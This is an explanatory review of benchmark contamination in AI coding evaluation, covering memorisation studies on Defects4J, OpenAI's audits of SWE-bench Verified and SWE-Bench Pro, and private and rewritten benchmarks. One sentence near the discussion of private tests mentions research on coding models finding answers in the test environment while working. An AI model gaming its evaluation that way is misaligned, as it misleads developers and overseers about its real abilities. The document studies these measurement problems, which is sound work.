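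Llama 3.1 is another problem for the memory explanation. It had the largest drop of the seven, yet Ramos and colleagues had found little sign that it had memorised Defects4J. For Claude and GPT-4o, the most harmful rewrite was turning a chain of `else if` conditions into nested ones, while new names alone rarely did much damage. That may mean the models depend on common coding patterns in general and need not have memorised these particular bugs.

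GitBug-Java should help distinguish memory from brittleness, because a brittle model should also do worse on newer bugs when they are rewritten. Claude and GPT-4o did not, which suggests memory. But their results rest on only 37 and 17 bugs respectively, too few to rule out a drop of four or five points. GPT-4o-mini, with 15 bugs, fell further on GitBug-Java than on Defects4J. The models may also have seen some of the newer bugs in training, since the bugs date from January to October 2023 and De Koning and colleagues put the three models' training cutoffs at October or November of that year.

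Memory and brittleness probably both contributed to the drop. Even if memory caused all of it, the drop would not measure how much leakage had inflated the scores, because a model might recognise a well-known function under new names and still recall the fix. The stronger models, though, kept most of their success after the rewriting.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about Defects4J. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. For repair, they replaced a growing share of each program's variable names with random ones, in five steps, and recorded the largest fall in performance between consecutive steps. On this measure of sensitivity, Defects4J scored 0.2 to 0.4, while the other repair benchmarks scored 0.5 to 0.8. They took the low score as a sign that the models had learned general repair skills.

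But renaming was their only change to the code, and De Koning and colleagues found that changes in structure did more harm. Djiré and colleagues also say that a model that has seen many copies of a text may cope with small changes to it. In that case, a low score could come from thorough memorisation.

High sensitivity scores are also hard to interpret. The most sensitive repair benchmark was ConDefects, a large set of faulty Java and Python programs, but leakage is unlikely to be the reason because Zhou and colleagues had found only 8 leaked items among its roughly 2,900. Djiré and colleagues themselves say that a high score can also mean that a model lacks the knowledge to solve the altered problem.

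### Does a low score rule out memorisation?

Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026) offer a simpler argument in *ASAD*. ASAD is a repair system that uses a single AI agent for easy bugs and a team of agents for hard ones. Its best fix rate on Defects4J was 32.5%. They argue that the models must have been reasoning, because the rate should have been close to 100% if they had memorised the solutions.

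This rules out only complete memorisation. Suppose a model could fix 22.5% of the bugs by reasoning and had memorised the fixes for another 10%. Its score would be 32.5%, more than two fifths higher than without leakage.

Zhou and colleagues' results also show that leaked answers don't always produce high scores. They tested a version of StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems, some of which were in its training data. On the first attempt, it solved 4.4% of the leaked problems and 0.9% of the others. The leaked problems may have been easier, since people tend to copy popular ones. Even if memorization caused the whole difference, the model still failed on more than 95% of the leaked problems.

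Majdoub and colleagues also cite Ramos and colleagues' finding that newer models memorise less. That finding covers the Llama and Mistral families, but ASAD also ran on models Ramos and colleagues had not tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3. Finally, Majdoub and colleagues argue that ASAD beat simpler ways of using the same models, which they would not expect if the fixes came from memory. This argument has the same weakness as Xia and Zhang's about ChatRepair, because the simpler system's score may already include remembered fixes, and extra attempts and feedback could help a model recall more of them.

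## What does contamination mean for judging how well AI models code today?

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which had become a standard test of AI coding, and urged other developers to stop too. Its reasons, given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), were that models had learned some of the answers in training, which raises scores, and that many of the hardest tasks had faulty tests, which mostly lowers them. A published score could therefore be too high or too low.

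### What the models could recite

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each starts from an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers had already resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. Some tests check that the change resolves the issue, and others check that it breaks nothing else.

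The issues and their fixes are public. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its answer, and 15 turns to get details from the other model. A separate judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published one case for each model.

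Gemini's answer is the most convincing. The prompt gave only the task's ID, `django__django-11099`, which contains the project's name (Django, a web framework) and a number. Gemini described the fault, a username check that accepts a line break at the end, and wrote the corrected code with the right file and line numbers.

GPT-5.2 had more help, because its prompt quoted part of an issue about avoiding a database query when there is no username. Checking for a missing username is the obvious fix, but GPT-5.2 also checked for a missing password, which the real fix does and the prompt didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two new lines, which it had memorised, in the wrong place. The developers put them after the code that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, where they could block valid logins.

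The Claude example is weaker. Claude quoted a comment and the code beneath it from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the fix was to delete those lines, which a model attempting the task would see anyway. The prompt also already included the purpose of the change. Claude had clearly memorised some of Astropy's code, but it may not have memorised the fix.

The Gemini and GPT-5.2 cases are still much stronger evidence than ChatGPT's 2023 list of the Defects4J projects, which it could have learned from papers about the benchmark. A model could hardly produce the details of a particular fix from an ID number unless the fix, or a close description of it, had been in its training data.

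However, OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks the models could recite, and it found these cases by searching hard for them. Reciting a fix when questioned also doesn't prove that a model relies on it when doing the task normally.

### Faulty tests, and how leaked details help to pass them

OpenAI also audited 138 of the tasks, chosen because an earlier model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very good programmer. If all the unaudited tasks are sound, these 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

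In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description left out. The tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests cover three.

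These flaws make the tasks harder for a model that works only from the description. A model trained on the fix, or on text about it, may supply the missing detail. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes, which any experienced Django programmer might also have read, so it isn't always clear whether a model is using a leaked answer or ordinary professional knowledge.

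GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed" to it in training. That is plausible for gains this small, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 solutions depended on leaked details. Some may have come from good guesses about what the tests would check.

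### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder signs of leakage there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, counted 200 of those as broken, and human engineers counted 249.

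Most of the flaws again made tasks harder, but some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The agents flagged 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks for this, and the engineers flagged 9.4%. Excluding those leaves 170 to 180 flawed tasks that even a model that codes well should tend to fail. A model that failed all of them could score at most 77%. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have guessed the missing requirements, worked them out from the surrounding code or remembered them, but the audit doesn't show which.

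The best score had been 23.3% eight months earlier. The flaws were there throughout, so they can't explain the 57-point rise by themselves. Leakage may account for some of it, but OpenAI had found few signs of recall on this benchmark, so most of the rise is probably real improvement.

Such flaws are hard to keep out of a benchmark. Three experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, argue that human reviewers can't reliably catch hidden assumptions and brittle scoring in tasks this complex, and they built an AI system to look for them.

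### New, rewritten and private tasks

The simplest protection against leakage is to use tasks newer than the model's training cutoff, as Zhang and colleagues did with EvalGPTFix. This works only until developers train the next model. The contest entrants' corrected programs had been on AtCoder since 2023, and Zhang and colleagues added the benchmark's address to their paper in April 2024, so later models may have been trained on both the programs and the benchmark. GitBug-Java has the same problem because its bugs also date from 2023.

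Benchmark makers therefore have to keep replacing their tasks, which makes progress hard to follow. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is a recent example. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. Cognition also chose larger tasks and marked them more strictly. Either change would lower scores without any leakage, so the drops may not be due to removing leaked tasks.

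Rewriting old bugs keeps more of the comparison. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRepair*, used this method to check a repair system that shows a model only the code that contributed to a test failure. They ran it with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, on 483 Defects4J bugs and on versions of the same bugs that other researchers had rewritten without changing what the code does. The rewritten set came out in October 2024, after DeepSeek-V3's training cutoff. CausalRepair fixed 313 of the originals and 289 of the rewritten bugs, a drop of 8%. The same model with a plain prompt fell by at least a third, to 97 fixes. (Wu and colleagues give its original total as 146 in one place and 157 in another.)

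They conclude that memorisation is unlikely to be the only reason for CausalRepair's success. This modest claim is probably right, but memorisation could still have helped, because the rewritten bugs need essentially the same fixes as the originals, which have been public for years. The rewritten versions have also been public for two years, so newer models may have trained on them.

Private tasks avoid this if their owners keep them private, but they take a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this takes more work than most standard benchmarks. The top models in their October results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.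 In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Epoch's result shows that even the models with the best benchmark scores can fall short of what an employer expects. It can't show whether leakage had raised those scores, and Epoch's tasks go well beyond coding. Outsiders also have to trust Epoch's judgment of what counts as good enough. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, makes the general point that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise.

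Private coding tests can also be very small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, none of it on the public internet. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so replacing one could change the score by up to ten points.

New, rewritten and private tasks all guard against a model reusing answers it learned in training. But a model may also find an answer in the test environment while it works. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) investigated this separate problem in current coding models.

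### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

If leakage were the main reason for rising scores, private benchmarks should hold out longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart, and measure this by comparing the best score, s<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, s<sub>5</sub>:

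saturation = exp(−R<sup>2</sup>), where R = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>) / (standard error of the difference)

Saturation runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.7 or more counts as high. If the best model scores 80% and the fifth best 75% on a test with 400 questions, their formula gives a standard error of about 13 points, so R is 0.38 and saturation is 0.87. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 6 points and saturation to 0.49, because the same 5-point gap is less likely to be due to chance.

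Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, so Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't keep a benchmark useful. They suggest that if developers repeatedly tune their models for the same kind of test, the models will end up with similar scores even if no answers leak.

This is weak evidence against leakage as the main source of rising scores. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If leakage had doubled the share of saturated benchmarks from a quarter to a half, a sample of four would usually be too small to show it. The formula also measures how closely the top models' scores bunch together, not how far they have risen. Five models could bunch at 30% or at 90%, and leakage that raised all five scores equally could leave the gaps between them unchanged.

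Older benchmarks were slightly more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Leakage would produce that pattern, but so would years of tuning or real progress.

### What to ask of a coding score

OpenAI says that accurate measurement matters because it uses these results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. An inflated score might lead a developer to trust a model with work it can't do reliably, while one that is too low might cause the developer to miss a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems.

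Companies also use the scores to choose which tools to buy. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. He proposes a rule for anyone who publishes such scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". For a reader, his proposal comes down to five questions:

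- Who reviewed the tasks, and what did they remove?
- Do the tests require anything that the task description leaves out?
- What did the testers do to prevent or detect leakage?
- If some of the tasks are cleaner than the rest, how did the model score on those alone?
- How much uncertainty remains?

The EvalGPTFix results suggest one more question, which is how many attempts the model had, since repeated attempts more than doubled ChatGPT's score there.

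Developers rarely answer all of these questions. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the overall findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted possible memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score but gave no corrected figure. It also reported 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark, without giving results for other companies' models or explaining how it chose or checked the tasks.

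Part of Ganhotra's proposal is for benchmark makers to publish a list of the unstated details that their tests require. Future models may learn that list in training and pass for the wrong reason. It would be safer to put the details in the task descriptions, so that every model has them.
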